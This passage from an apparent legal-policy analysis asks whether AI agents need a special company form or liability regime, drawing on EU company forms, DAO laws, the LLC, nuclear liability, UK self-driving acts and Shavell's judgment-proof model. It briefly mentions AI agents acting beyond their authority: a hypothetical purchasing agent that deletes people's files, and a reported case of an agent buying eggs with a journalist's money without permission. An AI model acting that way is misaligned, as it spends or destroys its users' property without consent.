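According to the March 2026 report, investment in AI is much higher in the United States and China than in Britain, although neither country has a specific rule protecting AI-generated works. Chinese courts have found copyright in some of these works under ordinary law. An AI industry can therefore grow without a specific rule, but the comparison can't show that Britain's section 9(3) had no effect, because the United States and China also have larger markets and more capital.

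The American conclusion is easier to accept for ownership than it would be for liability. Anyone can use an AI-generated picture that no one owns, and the developer still earns money from subscriptions. But if no one is liable when a purchasing agent deletes people's files, those people bear the loss.

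## How much have special company forms been used?

The closest precedents for a company built around an AI agent are the company forms that several legislatures have each created for one kind of organisation. The EU designed one for large cross-border businesses in 2001 and another for cooperatives in 2003. Vermont, Wyoming, Utah and Malta later passed laws for organisations that run on blockchains. Few businesses used the European forms in their early years, and official figures on the blockchain forms are scarce.

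### The European Company

A European Company, or SE (from the Latin *Societas Europaea*), is a public limited company that can move its registered office to another member state without closing down and starting again. Governments negotiated for more than 30 years before agreeing on it. They intended it for businesses that already worked across borders, so the founders must be existing companies with links to more than one member state and must put in at least €120,000 of capital.

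The law creating the European Company required a review after five years. By June 2010, founders had registered 595 of these companies, about 70% of them in the Czech Republic or Germany, according to the European Commission's *The application of Council Regulation 2157/2001 of 8 October 2001* (2010). Nine of the 30 countries where the form was available had none.

Many of the 595 companies had little or no business. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2010) reports that about 25% had five or more employees and 6% had fewer than five. Another 14% were operating but seemed to have no employees, and 13% were shelf companies, which professional providers set up to sell. The number of employees was unknown for the remaining 42%, so the number of companies with at least five could have been between about 150 and 400.

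A simple count also understates the importance of the European Company form, because its users included the insurer Allianz and the chemicals company BASF. The average European Company, excluding shelf companies, had a balance sheet of €524 million.

Two of the three main reasons businesses gave the Commission for not using the European Company form were its cost and the slow, complex procedure. The companies interviewed had spent about €784,000 on average to become a European Company, not counting Allianz, which spent €95 million, and BASF, which spent €5 million. The procedure included negotiating with employees about their role in the company before it could register.

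The third was legal uncertainty, mostly because the EU rules refer to national law on so many points. The European Commission concluded that the statute had created "27 different types of SEs" instead of one. Managers also had to explain the unfamiliar form to banks, customers and suppliers. A company run by an AI agent would probably get the same questions from them, and harder ones about who could sign for a loan.

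Some of the promised benefits proved small. Only 49 European Companies had moved their registered office. The form also attracted businesses that wanted to merge across borders, until a separate directive let ordinary companies do so too.

Trade unions reported that a few companies had become European Companies to keep worker representation at its old level as they grew, a use that legislators had not advertised. German law gives workers more seats on a company's supervisory board when it passes 500 and then 2,000 employees. If success is measured by registrations, these conversions count as successes, although the workers may see them as a loophole. A form for AI agents could gain users in the same way if it let owners avoid liability.

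The European Commission considered amending the European Company statute but decided in December 2012 that the benefits did not justify reopening a hard-won compromise. The form still spread, and by 2018 the European Trade Union Institute's database listed more than 3,000 European Companies, most of them Czech.

### The European Cooperative Society

A cooperative is a business that its members own and run for their own benefit, such as a dairy owned by farmers. The European Cooperative Society was meant to let cooperatives work across borders, as the European Company did for other businesses, but it had far fewer users. The European Commission's *The application of Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003 of 22 July 2003* (2012) found that 24 existed in November 2011, in ten countries. Slovakia had the most with seven, but six of those shared an address and a line of business and were probably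 shelf companies.

The Commission had employment figures for 12 of the 24 cooperatives. Those 12 employed 32 people in total, 23 of whom worked for two of the cooperatives. The Commission knew the turnover of two cooperatives, which was €1,000 for one and less than €15,000 for the other. No existing cooperative had converted to the new form, and none had used it to merge or to move its registered office.

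The businesses and organisations consulted complained about cost, complexity and references to national law, as they had with the European Company. But they gave more weight to the fact that most cooperatives are small and serve members in one area. A simpler statute would not have given these cooperatives a reason to operate in several countries.

The few cooperatives that operated on a European scale did so without using the form. Coopernic, a purchasing alliance of large retailers from several countries, registered as a cooperative under Belgian law. Two dairy cooperatives, Friesland Foods and Campina, also merged without it.

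The European Parliament concluded from the small numbers that the statute was poorly suited to cooperatives, even though entrepreneurs had expressed interest in it, as Bollettino ADAPT reports. The European Trade Union Confederation replied that nobody had properly assessed whether cooperatives needed an EU form at all, according to worker-participation.eu. The choices of Coopernic and the dairies support the unions, because national law was good enough for them even though they had the size and cross-border business that the form was designed for.

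### EU Inc, the new plan

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a third form, EU Inc, also known as the "28th regime" because it would exist alongside the 27 national systems. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the European Company as ill-suited to start-ups, and the proposal reverses most of the features businesses had complained about.

| | European Company | European Cooperative Society | EU Inc (proposed) |
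|---|---|---|---|
| Possible founders | Existing companies with links to more than one member state | Cooperatives, companies or at least five people, from two or more countries | Any person or company |
| Minimum capital | €120,000 | €30,000 | None |
| Cost of setting up | About €784,000 on average among companies interviewed | No average available | Under €100 |
| Number registered | 595 in June 2010 | 24 in November 2011 | Forecast of about 1,670 in the first year |

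Founders could register a company in under 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *EU Inc*. This time limit, along with a price cap, would apply to people who use a standard template. To avoid creating 27 national versions again, the proposal sets out common rules on founding, running, financing and closing a company, which every member state would have to put into its own law (European Commission's *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026)). Most tax and employment rules would still differ between countries, and the Commission rejected common rules on workers' seats on company boards because it saw no political support for them.

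The Commission also considered limiting EU Inc to innovative companies and decided against it. A new start-up has no research spending or sales to prove it is innovative, and a company that later stopped meeting the definition would have to change its legal form. A company form reserved for AI agents would have both problems. An owner would have to show at registration that the software was autonomous enough, and might have to convert the company if a person took over some of its decisions.

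The Impact Assessment Report's forecasts for the different ways of founding an EU Inc company add up to about 309,000 companies over ten years. That would be far more than 595, but many of the founders would otherwise have registered an ordinary national company. For them, the estimated saving on registration is between €550 and €1,300. The larger hoped-for benefit, which is much harder to measure, is that investors would no longer have to study a different company law in each country.

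The evidence of demand is also mixed. In the public consultation, more than 80% of respondents said differences between national company laws were a serious barrier. But about 80% of the 1,467 replies came from companies, founders and investors who had chosen to take part. Of the 245 respondents who had given up on setting up a company, 71% had been trying to start one in their own country. Slow registration at home may have discouraged them more than the lack of a European form did, and a member state can speed up registration by itself.

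The member states' governments adopted a negotiating position on 23 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026)). Days later, Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported that the plan had stalled in the European Parliament, where parties and trade unions warned that it would weaken workers' rights, and said that adoption in 2026 would be difficult. An earlier proposal for a European form for small private companies failed in the Council after years of argument, partly over workers' rights.

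### What went wrong at bZx and Ooki?

Argentina's bill would make the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) a type of company, but many DAOs start without any legal form. Their members vote with digital tokens. Some founders assumed that nobody could be sued if they registered nothing. Two American cases over the same project showed that victims and regulators might sue the token holders.

The project, bZx, let people lend cryptocurrency and trade with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran it through an LLC until August 2021, when they handed control to a DAO whose token holders could vote on changes. That November a hacker tricked a developer into opening a malicious file, obtained the keys to some of the project's funds and stole about $55 million.

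Some of the users who had lost money sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are a general partnership, even if they never meant to form one, and each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. In March 2023 a federal judge held that the users had plausibly alleged a partnership among the token holders, including two investment firms. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, not whether anyone had to pay.

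The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, pursued the same project after the DAO renamed itself Ooki. It accused the founders of trying to make the business "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 the founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading business. It served the papers through a help chat box and an online forum. The court accepted that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. The DAO did not defend itself, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542.

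The CFTC's settlement order treated anyone who had voted with their tokens as a member personally liable for the DAO's debts. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would punish people for taking part in decisions. The court did not settle the point.

The risk would be similar for an AI agent with several owners. If ten people pooled their money to run the purchasing agent for profit without forming a company, the seller and the owners of the deleted files could argue that each of the ten owed the full $3.4 million. Forming an ordinary LLC would normally protect passive investors. The firm in the original case is already a company, so it doesn't have this problem.

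### Vermont, Wyoming, Utah and Malta

The American statutes give DAO members limited liability, but in different ways.

| Law | What it creates | Main special condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, 2018 | An LLC that elects to be "blockchain-based" | Its operating agreement must explain how the blockchain is used and how members vote |
| Wyoming, 2021 | An LLC labelled as a DAO | It must be possible to update the software |
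| Utah, 2023 | A separate legal entity for DAOs | Organisers must meet technical standards, such as publishing the code |
| Malta, 2018 | A certificate for the technology, with no legal personality | An approved auditor must examine the system |

Vermont and Wyoming mostly added labels and default rules to the LLC, which was already very popular. Wyoming's original law let founders choose management by algorithm, which makes it an important precedent for Delaware's draft. In 2022 the legislature amended the law to give management to the members, or to the members and the software jointly. A Wyoming DAO must still have members, unlike the ownerless company that Bayern described.

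Some of Wyoming's conditions fit DAOs badly. The state requires that a DAO's software can be updated, but many projects deliberately use software that nobody can change, so that users don't have to trust whoever controls the updates. A DAO also dissolves if it takes no action for a year, even if it is working well and has nothing to vote on. Limited liability didn't protect DAOs from other laws. American CryptoFed, the first to register in Wyoming, was soon in a dispute with the federal securities regulator over its tokens.

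In 2024 Wyoming added a different form, an unincorporated nonprofit association for groups of at least 100 members. It can do business but can't distribute profits as dividends, and it can exist without registering. That suits people who want little contact with the state, but it means nobody can count how many groups use the form.

Utah drew on a model law by COALA, a research network. Under the model law, if a DAO refuses to obey a court order to pay, the members who voted against paying become personally liable in proportion to their votes. This works only if the court can identify them.

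Malta's Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act lets a public authority certify that blockchain software does what its developers say it does, and the authority later extended certification to AI. A certificate may reassure customers, but it provides no assets to pay damages and no new defendant to sue, so the Act is less relevant to liability than its reputation suggests.

None of the three states appears to publish regular counts of these entities, and Malta's scheme seems to have had few applicants. Searching Wyoming's register for names containing "DAO" would give a rough count, but it would include companies that never started trading. The lack of figures is a failure, because legislators in other states copied the idea without being able to check how it had worked. Delaware's draft at least requires a final report.

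### The Law Commission's 2024 scoping paper

The UK government asked the Law Commission to look at how the law treats DAOs. In its July 2024 scoping paper, the Commission concluded that DAOs did not currently need a special legal form.

One reason was that the term "DAO" covers several kinds of organisation. The paper distinguishes "pure" DAOs, which have no legal entity, from hybrid arrangements, which use a company or foundation for tasks such as signing contracts, and from ordinary legal entities that use blockchain software to run themselves. An investment club and a group of volunteer programmers may both call themselves DAOs but need different rules on profits and voting. The Law Commission found little agreement on what a single legal form for all DAOs should look like.

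Many DAOs had also found an existing form that suited them, often abroad. One example is the Cayman Islands foundation company, which can operate without members and was not created only for DAOs. Tax and financial regulation also affect where a DAO sets up, and a new English company form would not change either.

The Law Commission did see flaws in existing law. A pure DAO in England might be a partnership or an unincorporated association, and its members could be personally liable. The Commission suggested reviewing whether company law makes it unnecessarily hard to run a company using new technology, and whether England needs a nonprofit association with limited liability. Both changes would be open to everyone, so nobody would have to prove that an organisation was really a DAO.

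### Poor design or good alternatives?

If few businesses use a form because it is badly designed, the legislature should redraft it, but if few use it because ordinary companies already serve the same purpose, the form is unnecessary.

The best evidence of whether businesses needed a special form is what eligible businesses did instead of using it. If they gave up on their plans, they needed something that neither the special form nor ordinary law provided. If they went ahead with an ordinary company, as Coopernic did, the need was probably small. An evaluator would still have to check how much using an ordinary company cost them, because a business may put up with an expensive workaround.

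Some businesses have tried to get a special company form without going through its set-up procedures, which suggests that they wanted the form but that the procedures were poorly designed. About half of all European Companies began as shelf companies, and buyers told the Commission that they mainly wanted to save time and avoid a complex and uncertain process. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because selling shelf companies is common in the Czech Republic and Germany anyway, and little is known about what many buyers did with them.

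The 2010 review compared countries with stricter and looser rules for European Companies and found that stricter rules did not consistently go with fewer companies. Denmark and Greece gave European Companies flexible rules compared with their national companies, but Denmark had only two and Greece had none. France had strict rules and 19 European Companies. Countries also differed in how much the European name was worth and in how actively governments and advisers had promoted the form.

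A legislature can also fix the design and see whether use rises. When Congress corrected the main flaw in the boat-hull right, registrations stayed low. EU Inc would be a much bigger test because it would cut the price of a European form from hundreds of thousands of euros to less than €100. If few founders registered at that price, cost would no longer be a good explanation for low use.

By these tests, the European Company suffered from poor design and the European Cooperative Society mostly from a lack of need. DAOs are harder to classify because some of their members don't want to register with any government, so no company form will attract them. By contrast, most firms that deploy AI agents are already companies and can set up another one cheaply. Before creating a form for these firms, a legislature could ask them which projects they have abandoned because an ordinary company was unsuitable.

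## Which special legal regimes worked, and why?

A special legal form can have very few users for years and still succeed. The United States had fewer than 100 limited liability companies (LLCs) in the form's first decade and now has millions. Special rules for plant varieties and nuclear accidents have lasted for decades. Britain's newer rules for self-driving vehicles have no real record yet, but they deal directly with harm done by a machine that no human is controlling.

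### The limited liability company

Before 1977, most American business owners had to choose between low taxes and protection from the business's debts. A corporation protected its owners, but the government taxed its profits and then taxed the owners when they received them. At illustrative rates of 40% for the company and 30% for the owner, a $100 profit would leave the owner with $42. Partners paid tax only once, so they would keep $70, but they could lose their homes if the business failed. (Some corporations could avoid the double tax if they accepted other restrictions.)

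Hamill's *The Story of LLCs* traces the solution to Hamilton Brothers, a Denver oil exploration company that had been using Panamanian companies that offered both advantages. Its adviser Frank Burke drafted an American equivalent. Bills failed in Alaska in 1975 and 1976, but Wyoming passed one in March 1977.

The new form was useful only if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to tax it as a partnership. The IRS looked for four corporate features: limited liability, centralised management, freely transferable shares, and an existence that doesn't depend on its owners. A business with three or more of these paid tax as a corporation. Wyoming's law left out the last two, so an LLC should have counted as a partnership. But the IRS took more than three years to confirm this in a private ruling, and around the same time proposed taxing every business with limited liability as a corporation.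 It dropped that proposal in 1983 and promised to study the question. Only Florida copied Wyoming's law in these years.

On 2 September 1988 the IRS published a ruling that Wyoming LLCs were partnerships for tax purposes. By the end of 1993, 36 states had LLC laws, and by the end of 1996 all 50 did.

| Period | LLCs |
|---|---|
| First decade | Fewer than 100 in total |
| 1993 | 17,000 |
| 1995 | 119,000 |
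| 1999 | 589,000 |
| 2001 | 809,000 |
| 2017 | 2,696,149 |

The figures from 1993 onwards count LLCs that filed federal tax returns, so they leave out most single-owner LLCs, which don't usually file a separate return. The last figure comes from Hamill (2021), in *Some Musings as LLCs Approach the Fifty-Year Milestone*. Muñoz Padrós (2024), in *The rise and rise of the LLC*, describes the LLC as the dominant legal form in the United States.

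By 1987, the LLC had attracted far fewer businesses in ten years than the European Company did in about six. Businesses wanted the LLC, but they were held back by a single IRS decision that Wyoming did not control. The Wyoming Secretary of State (2023) gives much the same explanation, that Washington and other states had not fully accepted the idea. An evaluator who only counted users would have called the LLC a failure, and would have needed to ask lawyers why they avoided it to learn about the IRS obstacle.

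A company form for AI agents might also depend on decisions by outsiders, such as a bank's refusal to open an account for a company managed by software. Delaware's proposed trial could end before outsiders decide, so a low number of companies using the form might mean little.

The tax ruling alone didn't make the LLC popular. Early laws required all members to agree before anyone could transfer a full membership to an outsider, which suited only small, closely held businesses. Lawyers campaigned for years to improve the form, and ten volunteers held a conference call every Saturday morning for two years to draft a model law. From 1997 the IRS dropped its four-part test and let most unincorporated businesses choose how they were taxed. Hamilton Brothers never benefited, because the market for its kind of oil venture had disappeared by 1988. The LLC spread instead through finance, property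 and professional services.

However, having millions of users doesn't prove that the LLC benefited the public. Many of these businesses would otherwise have been partnerships or corporations, and some of their tax savings reduced public revenue. Before 1977, investors could already get a similar result from a limited partnership in which a corporation took on the unlimited liability. The LLC mainly made this arrangement cheaper and simpler, and it did nothing for people injured by a business.

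### Plant variety rights in the European Union

A plant breeder may spend ten years developing a new wheat, but anyone who buys the seed can grow more of it from the first harvest. In 1994 the EU created a special-purpose right that lets breeders control the production and sale of a new variety in every member state. The Community Plant Variety Office (CPVO), an EU agency, has run the system since 1995.

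To get the right, a breeder must submit the variety for a technical examination. Examiners check that it is distinct from known varieties, that its plants are uniform, and that it stays the same when propagated repeatedly. The variety must also be new to the market and have a suitable name. The right lasts 25 years, or 30 for some plants, including potatoes, vines and trees.

The law has two important exceptions. Under the breeders' exemption, anyone may use a protected variety to breed another without permission. Farmers may also save and resow seed from their own harvest for 21 species, such as certain cereals and potatoes. Small farmers pay nothing for this, and others pay the breeder a reduced fee.

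Breeders use the system heavily. According to the CPVO's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the office has received more than 86,000 applications since 1995 and granted 70,467 rights. Breeders filed 2,897 applications in 2025, down from a ten-year high of 3,555 in 2018. CPVO statistics (2026) show that the 2025 figure was 11.4% lower than in 2024, and that ornamental plants and farm crops each made up about a third of the total.

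The number of rights in force is better evidence than the number of applications, because owners must pay a fee every year to keep a right. They were still paying for 31,798 rights at the end of 2025. That year they gave up 1,939, or about 6% of those in force at the start. The fees also fund the office, so the system doesn't need money from the EU budget.

It is harder to show that the right leads to better crops. The consultancies GHK and ADAS evaluated the system's record since 1995 for the European Commission (2011). They concluded that it had stimulated breeding, according to EUIPO's *Impact of the Community Plant Variety Rights System on the EU Economy* (2022). But they struggled to define its contribution to agriculture because the data on seed markets were inconsistent. They also relied partly on surveying the plant-breeding sector, and that method has the same weakness as asking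 publishers about the database right.

EUIPO, the EU's trade mark office, gives much more precise figures. It estimates that without the system, EU production in 2020 would have been 6.4% lower for arable crops, 4.7% lower for vegetables, 2.6% lower for fruit and 15.1% lower for ornamental plants. It values the extra output at €13 billion and links it to almost 90,000 farm jobs.

These estimates deserve caution. EUIPO prepared them with the CPVO, which has an interest in the result. The researchers estimated how much of the growth in yields came from plant breeding, then attributed part of that to the EU right. The last step is the weakest, because 23 member states also have national plant variety rights that breeders could have used instead. The researchers also could not fully separate the right's effects from those of EU seed rules, which require proof from official trials that new farm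 crops are valuable.

The wider research is mixed. A 1985 study of the similar American right found that it had encouraged new soybean and wheat varieties, but could not establish that total spending on research had risen. UPOV, the international organisation for plant variety protection, has argued that the number of applications and rights indicates the benefits of protection, since breeders won't pay to protect varieties that nobody wants. These numbers are good evidence that breeders value the right, but they might have developed the same varieties without it. Lieberherr (2014) criticises UPOV's work for lacking a counterfactual in *UPOV report on the impact of plant variety protection*, a critique for a Swiss campaign group.

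Farmers and breeders both complain about the rules on saved seed. Supporters of farmers' rights argue that resowing part of the harvest is an old practice and that restricting it hurts poor farmers, especially in developing countries. Breeders say they lose royalties because they can't find out who is saving seed. A study for the International Seed Federation found that breeders collected 20% of potential wheat royalties in Canada but more than 94% in Sweden. A legal right to royalties may therefore be worth little without a way to collect them.

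The Commission has been evaluating the system again since February 2025, including whether the law balances innovation with the rights of farmers who save seed, according to MLex's *Breeders, farmers consulted on EU plant variety IP rights review* (2025). CPVO's *Shaping the Future of Plant Innovation* (2026) announced a public consultation, which ran from January to April 2026. The breeders' association Euroseeds told Seed World Europe (2026) that its members widely regard the system as the most reliable and cost-effective way to protect a variety across the EU.

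### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one severe accident could bankrupt them. Such an accident would also have left many victims unpaid. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed both problems by requiring that money be available for victims and capping the industry's liability.

The act places the cost of an accident on the reactor's operator, an approach called channelling. In many countries, victims of a nuclear accident may sue only the operator. American law lets them sue others, such as the company that supplied a faulty valve, but the operator's cover pays the damages no matter who is liable. This approach, called economic channelling, has almost the same financial result as allowing suits only against the operator. After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most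 of their legal defences. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, describes this as a type of "no-fault" coverage.

Compensation for a nuclear accident comes in two layers. Each site must carry $500 million of commercial insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, even if their own reactors were not involved. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability for one accident. Above that limit, Congress would decide whether to pay more.

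This shared layer solves a problem that also arises in the purchasing-agent case, where the firm's $500,000 falls $2.5 million short of the losses from the deleted files. If 95 firms using similar agents shared the shortfall equally, each would pay about $26,000. The act limits nuclear owners' payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the full amount.

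The government's role has shrunk. In 1957 commercial insurers could offer only $60 million of cover, so the government promised another $500 million. Congress introduced the shared layer in 1975. By 1982 there were enough reactors that the industry's own money exceeded the original $560 million, and federal cover for large operating reactors effectively ended.

Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report on the Price-Anderson Act by the end of 2021. A late draft of the resulting report, *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), concluded that the act had met its two main aims at negligible cost to the public. Between 1957 and 2018, people made claims over 243 alleged incidents, and insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, including $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. No accident has used up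 the first layer of insurance.

In its letter to Congress, the NRC recommended only modest changes to the Price-Anderson Act. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), it recommended a ten-year extension instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were starting to introduce new types of reactor. In 2024 Congress extended the act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

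These results show that the system handles small and medium-sized claims, but it is untested against a nuclear catastrophe because the United States hasn't had one. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

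Critics call the limit a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure the damage above it. The limit's value to operators depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion in damage, $83.7 billion of it above the limit. If the chance of such an accident were one in 100,000 per reactor each year, the expected damage above the limit would be about $837,000 per reactor a year. If the chance were one in a million, it would be about $84,000.

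The critics are right that the limit is a subsidy, but removing it might not help victims much. A reactor owner with $5 billion in assets could not pay $100 billion even if the law required it. The act makes other owners contribute, so victims would get up to $16.3 billion. A legislature could keep the shared contributions and abolish the limit, but owners might then refuse to build. The industry still says it needs the limit for new reactors.

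The system also depends on a size threshold that new technology may make outdated. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the shared layer, and operators need much less insurance for them. One planned type of power station would have six reactors of 77 megawatts each, sharing a single policy of no more than $74 million. Its total liability would be capped at $560 million, and the government would pay the difference between the insurance and the cap. A law that covered only AI models above a certain size could become outdated in the same way.

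### Automated vehicles in Great Britain

Drivers in Britain must insure themselves against injuring others, and the insurer normally pays only if the driver was at fault. If a car is driving itself, there may be no careless driver, so an injured pedestrian might have to prove that the software was defective.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer is much better placed to bring that claim than an injured pedestrian, because it has experts and may have seen the same fault in several accidents.

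The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with safety and criminal responsibility. Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the approval if the vehicle drives badly. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but not for offences such as leaving it uninsured.

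Interface modelled its proposal for AI agents on these acts. They make companies responsible without making the car a legal person. Victims can claim from an insurer, so they don't need to sue the car.

Neither act has been properly tested. The 2018 rule on insurers took effect in April 2021, but it applied only to vehicles the government had listed as able to drive themselves, and the list was empty when Parliament passed the 2024 act. Most of the 2024 act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of passenger services from spring 2026. The British acts are a promising design, but there is no evidence yet that insurers pay quickly or recover their money from manufacturers.

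### What do these regimes have in common?

| Regime | What the law applies to | Obstacle it addresses | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | A registered company | Having to choose between limited liability and a single tax | The company, with whatever it owns |
| EU plant variety rights | A variety that stays the same when propagated | Cheap copying of a variety that was expensive to breed | Not covered |
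| Price-Anderson Act | A licensed reactor | Liability too large for one company to bear | Insurers, then all large-reactor owners, up to a limit |
| British vehicle acts | An approved vehicle | Proving fault or a defect when nobody is driving | The vehicle's insurer, which can recover from those responsible |

In each case, officials can tell what the special rules apply to. A plant variety loses its protection if it doesn't stay uniform and stable, a requirement that would be hard for a regularly updated AI agent to meet. The LLC avoids this problem because the law applies to a registered company, whatever software the company uses. The British approach is a compromise, since the authorities can approve a vehicle and make a company responsible for it even as its software changes.

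Each regime also addresses a specific obstacle. Hamilton Brothers could name the tax rule that stood in its way, and reactor builders could name the risk they couldn't insure. Supporters of a status for AI agents often describe a more general mismatch between software and existing law, which makes it harder to check whether a new category has solved anything.

The regimes differ most in how they treat injured people. The Price-Anderson Act and the British vehicle acts make sure that somebody with money is liable, while the LLC protects owners and requires no insurance in return. The LLC's popularity shows that owners like limited liability when it comes with low taxes, but it is poor evidence that a similar company for AI agents would help the people those agents harm.

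How widely a regime is used also means different things depending on whether participation is voluntary. Businesses choose to form LLCs, and breeders choose to apply for plant rights, but reactor owners have to join the Price-Anderson system, so their universal participation is not evidence of its merits. Better evidence would be how quickly victims get paid, how much they recover, and whether operators take more care.

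A special legal regime won't necessarily succeed just because it covers a clearly defined object and addresses a specific obstacle. The American chip act did both, yet registrations almost stopped, probably in part because chips became harder to copy. Copying has remained a problem for plant breeders for much longer, because seeds still reproduce themselves.

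## Would suing the AI agent itself deter harm or compensate victims?

Unlike an American nuclear reactor or a British self-driving car, an AI agent sued in its own name might have little money or insurance. That would limit what victims could collect and make the agent's owner less careful.

### Why a poor defendant takes too little care

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) sets out the standard model of this problem. Suppose an accident causes a loss of L and the defendant has assets of K. The defendant can't pay more than it has, so it expects an accident to cost it the smaller of L and K. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by d is worth d × L to society as a whole, but only d × min(L, K) to the defendant.

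In the purchasing-agent case, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the agent will delete the files and cause the $3 million loss. An approval step costing $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. For a firm that could pay the whole loss, the step saves an expected $30,000 a year, so the firm adds it. A firm with only $500,000 can lose no more than that, so the step saves it an expected $5,000 a year, and the firm skips it. Skipping the step leaves the firm $15,000 a year better off on average and its potential victims $25,000 a year worse off.

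The firm breaks even when 1% of its assets equals $20,000, which happens at $2 million. More generally, the break-even capital is the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in risk. (Shavell assumes that taking care doesn't use up the firm's money. If the firm pays for the approval step in cash, it has $20,000 less to lose in an accident, and the break-even falls to $1.98 million.)

The firm may also use the agent when the expected harm exceeds what the agent earns. Without the approval step, the agent causes an expected $60,000 of harm a year, but the firm expects to pay only $10,000. The firm would therefore run the agent even if the agent earned only $15,000 a year.

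These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the approval step removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, and the break-even falls to $1 million. A company with $1.5 million would take the step under negligence, where it saves $30,000 in expected payments, but skip it under strict liability, where it saves $15,000. This is a drawback of strict liability for thinly funded AI companies, although victims still receive something under that rule when nobody was careless. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. The opposite happens in this example, so which rule produces more care seems to depend on the details.

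### What would make the owner more careful?

A legislature could require a company built around an AI agent to hold at least $2 million, which would give the owner just enough at stake to make the approval step worth paying for. The company would have to keep that money, not just start with it. If the agent spent $1.9 million on stock that nobody wanted, the company would have $100,000 left to lose, and the approval step would save it only $1,000 a year.

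Minimum capital also excludes firms that should use agents. With the approval step, the agent costs society $50,000 a year: $20,000 for the step and $30,000 in expected harm. A firm that earned $200,000 a year from the agent could easily cover that, but it couldn't use the agent if it had only $500,000 in assets. Steven Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that the best minimum in such a model is always lower than the possible harm. Setting the minimum slightly below the possible harm still gives firms nearly the right incentives, and it admits some firms whose activities are worthwhile.

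Compulsory insurance avoids much of this problem because a firm needs only enough money for the premium. If the insurer can check for the approval step and charges exactly the expected loss, full cover costs $60,000 a year without the step and $30,000 with it. The firm saves $30,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the step, so it has the same incentive as a firm that could pay for the accident out of its own funds.

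If the insurer can't check, the premium is $60,000 either way and the firm has no financial reason to take the step. Insurance can then make things worse, because an uninsured firm with $2.5 million would have taken the step to save $25,000, but a fully insured one would not. Making the firm pay the first $500,000 of any loss wouldn't solve this, because the step would save it only $5,000.

Insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour. They could probably check whether an AI agent has permission to delete files and whether backups exist. They would find it harder to judge how well staff write the agent's instructions or whether staff read what they approve. An update could also change the risk during the policy period.

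Firms with few assets have little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. The $500,000 firm expects to lose $10,000 a year without insurance, and five-sixths of any premium for full cover would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Owners who dislike risk may still buy insurance, but Shavell shows that even they won't if their assets are below a certain level.

A third approach, keeping the deployer liable, prevents the firm from reducing the value of the approval step to $500 by putting the agent in a company with $50,000. But it only puts the original $500,000 back at stake, which was already too little. Extending liability to a large developer would put enough money at stake. According to Shavell, this improves care if the additional party can observe and control what the original party does. A developer might build the approval step into its product, but it couldn't easily tell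 whether a customer's staff were using it properly.

| Rule | Expected yearly saving from the step | Is the step taken? | What victims get from a $3 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent company with $50,000, deployer not liable | $500 | No | $50,000 |
| Agent company and deployer both liable, with $500,000 in total | $5,000 | No | $500,000 |
| Agent company with $2 million of capital | $20,000 | Just breaks even | $2 million |
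| Full insurance, insurer can check the step | $30,000 | Yes | $3 million |
| Full insurance, insurer can't check | Nothing | No | $3 million |
| Large developer also liable | $30,000 | Yes, if the developer can ensure it | $3 million |

(The table leaves out the seller's $400,000 claim.)

Compensation and deterrence therefore don't always occur together. Insurance may pay victims in full but do nothing to prevent accidents. Negligence law may prevent accidents, but people harmed by a firm that was careful may receive no compensation.

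Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites a 2002 study of the American tort system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. For small losses, suing anyone is pointless. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) uses this and other incidents to compare liability with other policies. One alternative is a no-fault fund, which could pay victims quickly without a finding of blame. But if every deployer paid the same amount, the fund wouldn't reward careful deployers.

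### Could a penalty change the agent's own behaviour?

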